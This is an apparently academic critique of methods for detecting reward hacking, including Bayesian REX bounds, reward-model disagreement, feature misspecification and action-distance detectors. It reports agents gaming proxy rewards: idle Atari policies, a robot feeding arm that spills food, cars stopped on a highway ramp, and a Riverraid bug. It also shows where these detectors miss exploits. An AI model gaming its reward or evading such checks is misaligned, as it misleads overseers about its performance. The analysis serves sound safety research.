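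Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, did measure disagreement. They tested whether cautious initial training makes a language model less likely to exploit a reward model later. They trained three versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on human-preference data with Direct Preference Optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the original. They then trained each version further on the average score of three small reward models, while checking its accuracy on GSM8K.

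The measure of hacking sums the gap between the growth of the learned reward and the growth of accuracy over the whole run, ignoring periods when the gap is negative. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the three reward models' scores.

| Setting of β | Mean disagreement | Accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and hacking increase together, as defenders of the test would hope, but not by similar amounts. Between the last two settings, the accumulated gap more than triples while disagreement rises by 3%. No practical threshold would separate runs whose disagreement differs so little.

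The evidence is weak even for the ordering. With three settings of $\beta$, a random ordering would be perfectly increasing one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for the relation between $\beta$ and the gap, but an exact test on three points can't give a p-value below about 0.17.

The gap itself also seems unreliable. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by its absolute value at the start of the run plus a tiny constant, about 0.0000001. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3,000,000, probably because the model got no answers right in the first check, so every later accuracy was divided by the constant alone. An accuracy of 36% would produce a number of that size. A negative gap means that accuracy grew more than the learned reward on this scale, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the learned reward overestimating performance. The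 accumulated gap leaves out negative periods, so its low value for that run may reflect the scaling more than an absence of hacking.

Their explanation also has problems. They argue that cautious training narrows the range of answers, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three versions had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied a model's outputs are), at 0.81 to 0.82. In their proof, entropy rises with $\beta$, which is the opposite of what they claim.

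Sahoo and colleagues observed that the versions with more disagreement produced answers closer to the reward models' training data, with an average distance of about 0.163 at the highest $\beta$ and 0.175 at the lowest. If this holds up in a larger study, disagreement can't simply measure distance from the training data. For the test, it would be more useful to compare checkpoints within a single run, before and after the model starts to exploit the reward. They calculated the correlation between disagreement and the gap over time for each run, but they describe the results only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

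## Whether the posterior contains the true reward

If the model behind the posterior is correct, then given the data, the true reward is distributed like one more sample from the posterior. Any policy therefore has a 95% chance of being worth more than its 5% lower bound, even if someone chose it by searching for a high bound. If such a policy turns out to be a hack, either this was one of the 5% of cases where the true value falls below the bound, or the posterior was wrong.

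Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler mixes rapidly, and the preferences over the demonstrations are accurate. Ranking by game score met the last condition, but a human ranker would make mistakes, and the likelihood handles these badly because it treats each comparison as independent evidence. Misjudging just one of the 12 demonstrations can make up to 11 comparisons wrong at once.

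A sampler mixes rapidly if it moves around the whole posterior fast enough for its samples to represent the posterior. In most of the games, each step changed each of the 64 weights by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005, which moves the weight vector, whose length is 1, by about 0.04. In directions that the data don't constrain, such a random walk needs roughly a thousand steps to move well away from its starting point, even if the sampler accepts every step. By this rough estimate, the 9,750 retained samples contain about as much information as 100 independent ones.

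This matters for the detection of No-Op in Beam Rider. No-Op's values had a standard deviation of about 1,009, so a mean based on 100 independent samples has a standard error of about 100, which is as large as No-Op's mean of 102.5. In a second run of the sampler, the bound would probably still be very low, but the mean might not be high, and the rule flags a policy only when both are true. Running the sampler from several starting points would settle this, and each run takes about ten minutes on a laptop.

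### Missing features

Features are the hardest of the three conditions to check. The feature network learned only from the 12 demonstrations, so it had no examples of events that didn't occur in them. Brown and colleagues found signs that it had learned relevant features. In Enduro, some features rise when the player passes a car and others fall when a car passes the player, the two events that change the score. In Space Invaders, however, images reconstructed from the features tended to leave out the player's ship, although the researchers think the features probably still contain it. They leave detecting missing features to future work.

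To see how a missing feature affects the test, suppose the only feature is apparent progress, and its weight has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A hack earns 50 units of progress but causes 50 units of a harm that no feature measures, worth −2 per unit. An honest policy earns 30 units of progress and causes no harm.

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% lower bound | True value |
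|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30 | 3 | 25.1 | 30 |
| Hack | 50 | 5 | 41.8 | −50 |

The hack has the higher mean and bound, so the test ranks it first. More data of the same kind would increase this false confidence. If the standard deviation of the weight fell to 0.01, the hack's bound would rise to 49.2.

The result is very different if the model has a feature for the harm, even if the data give no information about that feature's weight. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for the weight, the hack's value has a standard deviation of about 100 and a bound of −114.7. The designer doesn't have to know how bad the harm is, or even that it is bad, as long as the model allows that it could be.

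Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this kind of failure in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. When the reward model's inputs included everything the preferences depended on, the resulting policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When they hid the features describing the food, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and the success rate fell to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without those features, so the robot had enough information to do the task and the failure came from the reward model.

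### Features that are present but misused

A neural network may not learn the true reward even when its inputs contain all the information needed to work it out. In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues gave a network such inputs and up to 52,326 comparisons with error-free labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
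|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the successful policy, so the fault was in the reward, not the policy's training. More data helped a lot in feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, but hardly at all in scratching. In a fourth task, making a simulated animal run, the two larger datasets produced a reward that was roughly right. The true reward for that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

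A posterior might have given a warning in the first task, where the arm learned to fold up and spin because high speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data. This resembles the ambiguity between points and survival time, and reward samples might have differed in how much they rewarded speed. The feeding robot is a harder case. Most of the training runs approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

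The inputs included the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, but the true reward depends on the distance between them. No linear reward on those inputs can represent a distance. Any linear reward that increases as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front keeps increasing as the spoon moves past it, so all the reward samples that fit the data would share this error. The features in Bayesian REX come from a neural network, which could in principle compute a distance. But in the scratching task, a network with all the necessary measurements did not learn to detect whether the robot had scratched the itch. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added a feature that indicated this directly.

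### A wrong model of the person

The likelihood can also be wrong about how people choose. Suppose answers have two features, quality and polish, and only quality matters. People judge quality correctly but choose as if each unit of polish were worth 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for this bias, so the bias ends up in the inferred reward. The posterior means approach 1 for quality and 0.5 for polish.

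In a hypothetical example, an honest policy has 30 units of quality and 10 of polish, and a suspect policy has no quality and 100 units of polish. The errors in the two weights are assumed to be independent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 after 100 comparisons and 0.04 after 10,000.

| Policy | Mean | Bound after 100 comparisons | Bound after 10,000 comparisons | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
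| Honest | 35 | 14.2 | 32.9 | 30 |
| Suspect | 50 | −15.8 | 43.4 | 0 |

The flagging rule catches the suspect policy with 100 comparisons but passes it with 10,000, when the suspect policy has both the higher mean and the higher bound. The early warning came from having little data, since the model treated its one wrong assumption as certain.

This is an example of a general theorem about Bayesian updating with a misspecified model. Let $P^*$ be the distribution that produces the data, which may not match the model's prediction $P_R$ for any reward function $R$. The mismatch between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

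$$\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_R) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P^*}\left[\log \frac{P^*(d)}{P_R(d)}\right].$$

With independent data and some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions in the model that make this divergence smallest. To see why, compare two reward functions. Each data point multiplies their posterior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods. By the law of large numbers, after $n$ data points

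$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_{R_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_{R_1}).$$

The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the closer of the two, however far it is from the truth. For example, people might prefer one option 70% of the time, while the only two reward functions in the model predict 60% and 90%. The divergences are then 0.022 and 0.154, so after 100 comparisons the odds in favour of the first are typically about 540,000 to one, although both are wrong.

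Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies which errors are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. For the Boltzmann model, the only harmless error is a wrong value of $\beta$, the confidence in the demonstrator. For a model that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators, essentially no errors are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds much the same for a third common model, maximal causal entropy, in which the demonstrator trades reward against randomness in its actions. The only harmless error in that model is a wrong weight on the randomness.

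Ranking every policy correctly is a strict standard, and a model that fails it may still be good enough to identify hacks. These results are also about demonstrations, so they don't carry over directly to comparisons. But they give little reason to expect that an approximately right model of human choice will produce an approximately right posterior.

### Uncertainty about the model of the person

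If we are uncertain about how people choose as well as about what they want, we can't infer what they want from their behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

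Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude the absurd ones. Someone who maximises $R$ behaves identically to someone who minimises $-R$, and the second description is hardly longer. Another very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such degenerate explanations are among the simplest available, and simpler than a realistic account of human biases. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since it depends on choosing a "reasonable" language for measuring simplicity.

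If the posterior gave equal probability to $R$ and $-R$ for every reward function, every policy would have a mean value of zero, and the mean couldn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The test therefore needs some assumption about people that the data can't supply. Some assumptions of this kind are hard to dispute, such as that people usually rank the better of two attempts higher. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. But a detector has to detect unusual behaviour, which may be what people judge least reliably.

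### Temperature, scale and the prior

A wrong $\beta$ may be harmless for ranking policies, but it affects the lower bound. Brown and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ for the Atari games and $\beta = 50$ for their grid worlds. Suppose one reward function puts the preferred demonstration ahead by one unit and another puts it behind by one unit. At $\beta = 1$, a single comparison makes the second 2.7 times less likely than the first, so both may appear among the reward samples. At $\beta = 50$, it makes the second about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely.

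Even $\beta = 1$ can imply great confidence in the rankings when episodes are long. In Beam Rider, the mean values of policies A and B differ by 5.6, and under the model, a person has only a 0.4% chance of misranking two demonstrations that far apart. That error rate suits rankings by game score, but it is optimistic for a person watching two mediocre players.

In the directions that the comparisons don't constrain, $\beta$ has no effect and the prior sets the width of the posterior. A uniform prior over vectors of length 1 with 64 weights gives each weight a standard deviation of 1/8. Before any data, the standard deviation of a policy's value is therefore an eighth of the length of its vector of feature counts. If the network expressed one feature in units half as large, that feature's count would double, and so would its contribution to this spread. The scale of the features comes from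 how the network was trained and doesn't reflect what people care about.

Fixing both the length of the weight vector and $\beta$ is also a substantive assumption. Researchers can fix either one without losing anything, but fixing both rules out some combinations of weights and $\beta$. Suppose that there are 66 comparisons, and in each the preferred demonstration has one more unit of progress and neither contains any harm. With $\beta = 1$, a reward function with a weight of 1 on progress gives each of these preferences a probability of 73%. Another has weights of 0.1 on progress and about −1 on harm, so harm matters ten times as much. It gives each preference a probability of only 52%, which makes the whole set about three billion times less likely. It would fit as well as the first if $\beta$ were 10 for it. In this example, the fixed scale counts strongly against the possibility that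 an unseen harm is very important, although the data contain no information about harm.

The prior also excludes weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return. The printed formula for this prior can't be right, since it requires an exponential to be negative, but the text explains the intended condition. Brown and colleagues added this condition so that agents could learn well from the rewards, and they argue that it only shifts the range of returns. That would be true if the same constant could be added to every demonstration's return, but a linear reward with fixed features doesn't generally allow this, especially when the demonstrations differ in length.

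The condition can therefore affect the test. If a policy has the same mixture of features as the worst demonstration, its value can't be negative under any reward sample, however long it continues. This excludes the possibility that playing badly is worse than not playing. That may be reasonable in a game, but a robot that performs a task badly can do damage.

### Credible bounds and coverage

Brown and colleagues define their goal as a bound that satisfies

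$$\Pr\big(J(\pi, R^*) \ge \text{bound}(\pi, D)\big) \ge 0.95,$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward and $D$ the data. People usually read this as a statement about coverage, meaning that if we repeated the procedure many times with new data, the bound would hold at least 95% of the time. The 5% quantile of the posterior is a credible bound, which means that the model assigns a 95% probability to the true value being higher. The two agree on average if nature draws the true reward from the prior and the data from the likelihood. For a particular true reward they can differ widely, even if the likelihood is exactly right.

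Suppose that a policy's value equals a single unknown weight. The prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data provide one estimate $x$ whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. The posterior has a mean of $x/2$ and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the 5% lower bound is $x/2 - 1.16$. How often this bound holds depends on the true weight:

| True weight | How often the bound holds |
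|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| −1 | 91% |
| −2 | 63% |
| −3 | 25% |

Averaged over the prior, the bound holds exactly 95% of the time. But it fails most often when the truth is much worse than the prior suggests, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. A weight of −3 or lower has a prior probability of about one in 740, so these failures hardly affect the average. If the prior was chosen for mathematical convenience, there is no reason to think such weights are that rare in reality.

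The Atari experiments can't measure coverage directly because the game score and the learned reward are on different scales. They can only show whether the bounds rank policies correctly. In their survey of learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues say valid inference is largely an open problem when people differ, when the choice of comparisons depends on earlier answers, and when the model may be wrong.

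### Whether a poor fit can reveal a missing feature

A model that is missing something important may explain people's behaviour badly, and we can measure that, which is a good reply to some of this criticism. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out that Bayesian methods normally infer which reward function is correct without checking whether any of them is. They studied a robot arm that learns from a person's pushes. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot's only feature is height above the table. If the push also lowers the arm slightly, an ordinary learner infers that she wants it closer to the table.

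Their method compares the push with the easiest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ the easiest one, and $k$ the number of joints, the estimated rationality is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

For an arm with seven joints, if a squared effort of 1 would have been enough, a push with a squared effort of 1.1 gives a $\hat\beta$ of 35, and a mostly sideways push with a squared effort of 10 gives about 0.4. Such a low value suggests the person was trying to change something the robot doesn't represent, so the robot learns little from the push.

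In recordings of 12 people, $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when they corrected a feature the robot knew about. In a second study, also with 12 people, the method reduced errors when people corrected a feature the robot didn't know about and made no significant difference otherwise. Participants noticed less unintended learning but didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task, which is unsurprising because the method doesn't identify the missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes the same limitation in a later version of the method. Deciding what counts as a low $\hat\beta$ also requires examples that someone has already labelled as relevant or irrelevant.

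For Bayesian REX, the corresponding check would be whether any reward function explains the rankings well. With 12 demonstrations and 64 weights, this check is almost useless, because some weight vector can reproduce even a random ranking unless the demonstrations' feature totals happen to be linearly dependent. Testing the posterior on comparisons it wasn't fitted to would be more informative, as would using many more demonstrations than features.

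Even then, a poor fit can reveal a missing feature only if the feature influenced the comparisons. In the example with progress and unseen harm, if no demonstration caused any harm, the model would predict every comparison as well as a complete model could. The robot experiments by Tien and colleagues also suggest that a good fit is weak evidence of a good reward. When the researchers added simulated human errors to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

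## Whether a wide spread marks an exploit or an unfamiliar policy

Under the flagging rule, a high mean with a low bound is a sign that a policy may be exploiting the reward. But the spread across reward samples can also be wide when a policy's behaviour is merely unfamiliar, and it can be narrow for an exploit whose features look ordinary. Both happened in the Atari experiments.

### The idle policy in all five games

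Brown and colleagues evaluated a No-Op policy in every game, including Beam Rider, where the rule flags it. In Enduro, the idle car creeps along the track and loses the race. In Space Invaders, the idle player soon gets shot. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the idle player never releases the ball. The table compares No-Op with the trusted policies, checkpoints A to D.

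| Game | Highest mean of A–D | Lowest bound of A–D | No-Op mean | No-Op bound | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 7.9 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | Yes |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 0.5 | 41.2 | 1.0 | No |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 48.2 | 245.9 | −31.7 | No |
| Seaquest | 56.0 | 10.8 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | No |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 3.8 | No |

In Enduro and Space Invaders, No-Op has a lower mean than every checkpoint, so nobody choosing by the mean would pick it and there is no exploit to detect. In the other three games, No-Op has a higher mean than every checkpoint, but the rule flags it in only one.

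Seaquest is a clear miss. No-Op never scores a point, yet its mean is 44 times policy D's and its bound is 33 times D's. (The caption of the Seaquest table describes the bound as low, which seems to be a leftover from another game. The same caption goes on to admit that the results make No-Op look much better than it is.)

Breakout is borderline because No-Op's bound of 1.0 falls between policy A's 0.5 and policy B's 3.7. Policy A scores about two points a game, so it barely plays. The rule flags No-Op if we trust only B, C and D, but not if we also trust A.

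The 2019 workshop version of the experiment had a much clearer result in Breakout. Brown and Niekum found a mean of 6,256.2 and a bound of −134.9 for No-Op, while the lowest bound for any checkpoint was −1.7. They used the same kind of demonstrations and the same idle strategy as in the 2020 version, but they learned 65 features from the rankings alone, scaled the weights to make their absolute values sum to 1, and used a uniform prior. They also let No-Op run for 99,994 steps, whereas the Breakout run in the 2020 table stopped at 7,000. Because all of these changed at once, we can't tell which change moved the bound.

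### How episode length affects the bound

As in Beam Rider, a longer episode multiplies both the mean and the bound of an idle policy by the same factor, so the sign of the bound per step is what matters. The next table gives the totals per 1,000 steps.

| Game | No-Op mean | No-Op bound | D mean | D bound | No-Op's length as a multiple of D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1.0 | −15.6 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 33.7 |
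| Breakout | 5.9 | 0.1 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Enduro | 74.0 | −9.5 | 135.3 | 49.6 | 0.9 |
| Seaquest | 24.7 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Space Invaders | 37.3 | 7.5 | 177.4 | 75.2 | 0.6 |

In Seaquest, No-Op earns about 0.0247 per step, the same as policy D. Its implied standard deviation is 40% of its mean, compared with 33% for D, and the lower bound turns negative only when that figure exceeds about 61%. The reward samples therefore vary almost as little for idling as for good play, and because No-Op's episode is 44 times as long, its mean and lower bound are both large.

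Stopping the Seaquest run earlier would not have led to a flag, which requires No-Op's mean to be above the best checkpoint's and its bound to be below policy A's. At these rates, No-Op's bound passes policy A's after about 1,280 steps, before its mean passes the best checkpoint's at about 2,270.

In Breakout, the rule would flag No-Op if the run stopped between about 2,360 steps, when No-Op's mean passes D's, and about 3,500 steps, when its bound passes A's. At 7,000 steps, the rule narrowly misses it. At the full 99,994 steps, No-Op's bound would be about 14, more than twice D's, and the rule would not flag it whichever checkpoints we trusted. The near-detection in Breakout therefore depends on when the researchers ended the run.

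The Seaquest data may explain why the reward samples agree about idling. Policy D's games last twice as long as policy A's, and the demonstrations came from the same kind of partly trained agent, so longer ordinary games tend to rank higher. If the 64 features barely distinguish idle frames from ordinary ones, every reward sample that fits the rankings will assign high reward to both. Better players also survive longer in Beam Rider, but its idle frames must differ from ordinary ones in features whose reward the rankings don't determine. Whether the test works therefore depends on how the feature network represents idle frames.

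### Hiding in Space Invaders

Human play in Space Invaders also shows the effect of run length, without such an extreme policy. One of the researchers played the game in eight ways. In "alternate columns", they shot only the aliens in the second and fourth columns, and in "hiding", they stayed behind a shelter and never fired. The table gives the mean and the bound for each whole run and for its first 600 steps.

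| Style of play | Length | Whole run | First 600 steps | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,225 | 198.3, 89.2 | 47.8, 22.8 | 515 |
| Alternate columns | 728 | 56.2, 25.9 | 34.6, 15.0 | 315 |
| Standing still and firing | 638 | 44.3, 18.6 | 40.9, 17.1 | 210 |
| Shooting own shelters | 712 | 47.0, 20.6 | 33.0, 13.3 | 80 |
| Fleeing | 722 | 45.1, 19.8 | 31.3, 11.9 | 0 |
| Hiding | 938 | 83.0, 39.0 | 32.4, 13.8 | 0 |
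| Missing on purpose | 867 | 66.0, 29.9 | 30.0, 11.3 | 0 |
| Seeking enemy fire | 266 | 0.5, −13.2 | – | 0 |

Over whole runs, hiding has a higher mean and a higher bound than shooting alternate columns, although it scores nothing. If the alternate-columns run were the trusted one, the hiding player would pass the rule. When all runs are cut to 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles rank highest. The order still isn't perfect, since standing still and firing ranks above shooting alternate columns. The scores also come from whole games, so they don't exactly match the play covered by the 600-step values.

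Dividing the learned reward by run length would not have been enough. Hiding still earns more per step over its whole run (0.088) than shooting alternate columns does (0.077), because the learned reward per step rises as the game goes on. The hiding player earns about 0.054 per step in the first 600 steps and about 0.150 in the remaining 338. The good player's rate also rises, tripling from 0.080 to 0.241.

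One reason may be that some features track time. One of the pre-training tasks was to estimate how far apart in time two frames are, and Brown and colleagues noticed that many Breakout features seemed to measure elapsed time. The approaching aliens might also account for the increase. Either way, a player who only survives earns reward at a growing rate.

Comparing runs over equal lengths is a sensible precaution, but it discards information. Survival is part of playing well in most of these games, and a policy might behave properly for 600 steps and then start to exploit something. The spread doesn't help here either, because over whole runs the bound ranks all eight styles in the same order as the mean, and the implied standard deviation is 32% to 35% of the mean for every style except seeking enemy fire.

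### A false alarm over the best Breakout policy

The opposite error also occurred in Breakout. The MAP policy, trained on the single most probable reward function, averaged 401 points, while Policy D averaged 41.2 and the best demonstration scored 32. Under the posterior, the MAP policy's mean of 98.2 is the highest of the six policies in the table, but its bound of −370.2 is by far the lowest, so the rule flags the policy with the highest average game score.

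If the values were roughly Gaussian, about 37% of the reward samples would give the MAP policy a negative value, compared with about 5% for No-Op. By this measure, the MAP policy, which plays Breakout extremely well, is much riskier than No-Op, which never releases the ball.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the MAP policy is simply outside the range of the data. None of the demonstrations comes from a policy that hits the top layers of bricks, so the rankings don't rule out that only the lower layers should be hit. The numbers fit this explanation. The MAP policy's implied standard deviation is about 61 times policy D's. Its games are 8.6 times as long, which accounts for part of the difference, but its spread per step is still about seven times as large.

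In the 2019 version, the Breakout MAP policy had a bound of 75.7, against 11.6 for policy D, and would have passed. But that version has a narrow false alarm in Enduro. Brown and Niekum report a bound of −176.5 for the MAP policy there, just below the lowest checkpoint bound of −163.9, even though the policy scored 569.7 points, compared with 215.6 for policy D. The policy's mean was also more than three times the highest checkpoint's.

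The posterior gave the Breakout policy a 37% chance of having a negative value, and that probability may have been right even though the value turned out to be positive. Someone who had seen only these 12 demonstrations, and knew nothing else about Breakout, couldn't tell whether the upper bricks count. The flag therefore means that the demonstrations leave the policy's value uncertain, and the person who receives it still has to find out whether the policy is an exploit.

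### Why the spread measures distance from the data

The connection between spread and unfamiliarity follows from the form of the posterior. Take a Gaussian prior in which each weight independently has mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two demonstrations' feature totals, and $p_i$ the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed preference. Near its peak, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ satisfies

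$$\Sigma^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\tau^2} I + \beta^2 \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

Each comparison reduces the uncertainty along its own $d_i$, and most of all when its outcome was hard to predict.

Now split a policy's feature counts into two parts, $\Phi_\pi = a + n$. The part $a$ is a combination of the vectors $d_i$, and $n$ is perpendicular to all of them. Since $d_i^\top n = 0$ for every comparison, the data term does nothing to $n$, which leaves $\Sigma n = \tau^2 n$. The variance of the policy's value is then

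$$s_\pi^2 = a^\top \Sigma\, a + \tau^2 \|n\|^2.$$

More comparisons of the same demonstrations shrink the first term but can't change the second. The length of $n$ is the distance from the policy's feature counts to the space the comparisons span. With 12 demonstrations, that space has at most 11 of the 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 53 in which $n$ can be large. Bayesian REX uses weight vectors of length 1 instead of a Gaussian prior, but a Gaussian with $\tau = 1/8$ is a good approximation in the directions the data don't constrain.

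The second term doesn't depend on whether the unfamiliar features are good or bad. Suppose the demonstrations give the weight on lower bricks a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They contain no upper bricks and no uses of a glitch, so the weights on those two features keep their prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The true weights are 1 for an upper brick and −1 for a use of the glitch.

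| Policy | Lower bricks | Upper bricks | Glitch uses | Mean | 5% lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Expert | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 | −36.0 | 70 |
| Exploit | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | −36.0 | −10 |

The rule flags both the expert and the exploit. No other threshold or measure of risk would separate them, because the posterior distributions of their values are identical.

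A policy can look very strange to a person without being distant in this sense. If a policy idles for 44 times as long as a normal game, but its features point in the same direction as the differences between good and bad demonstrations, $n$ is small and the relative spread is ordinary. That fits the Seaquest miss, while a large $n$ fits the Breakout false alarm. The formula also agrees with the audit of language models by Bou and colleagues, where the variance of an answer's reward was almost perfectly correlated with its distance from the training data.

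The spread could still be useful if most policies with high mean rewards and unfamiliar features were exploits. An optimiser tends to leave the range where the proxy was reasonable. In all five environments Laidlaw and colleagues examined, training on the proxy led to states and actions that were very unlikely under the reference policy. But an agent that learns to play better than its demonstrators also leaves that range.

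### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

If the spread is largely a measure of distance, we could measure distance directly and skip the posterior. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four environments and found that larger networks often got more proxy reward and less true reward. For four of the nine, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, and larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp. Since such changes come with little warning, they looked for a way to detect them without the true reward.

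Their detectors start from one trusted policy, which somebody has checked and found acceptable. They run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its distribution over actions, $P$, with the distribution $Q$ that the trusted policy would have used in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

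Another is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The detector's score is either the average distance over the run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances. The table gives the probability that a random problematic policy gets a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Average JSD | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
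|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic response, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

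Each detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and none is best on every task. The samples are also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so 81.0% means 17 of them. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which should have made detection easier.

The third row is the most surprising. It covers the kind of proxy that led larger networks to stop the car on the ramp, which anyone watching would notice, yet the average distances do hardly better than guessing. The trusted network in this task had a single hidden layer of four units. Larger networks that drive acceptably may also act quite differently from it, in which case a large distance wouldn't indicate a problem, as in the Breakout false alarm.

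Pan and colleagues also describe an Atari game, Riverraid, in which some agents survived unusually long by playing well and others by exploiting a bug. The player flies a plane up a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and counted the game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks typically shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more points because they passed more checkpoints. Some agents instead used a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running. Both kinds of agent survive for a long time and seldom shoot, so a detector might rate their behavior as equally unfamiliar.

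### A guarantee for staying near a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy can't be hacking if it gains enough proxy reward while staying close enough to the reference policy, or "in distribution", as Laidlaw puts it in his talk. They don't try to tell good unfamiliar behaviour from bad.

To derive the bound, shift and scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Call the rescaled true reward $Z$ and the rescaled proxy $\tilde Z$, with correlation $r$. The proxy then consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part $V$ that doesn't:

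$$\tilde Z = rZ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;V.$$

Here $V$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Write $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ for the share of time, suitably discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The chi-squared divergence measures how far these shares are from the reference policy's:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

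By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ can change the average of $V$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The proxy gain is therefore at most $r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] + \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. If the right side is positive, $\pi$ does better than the reference policy and isn't hacking.

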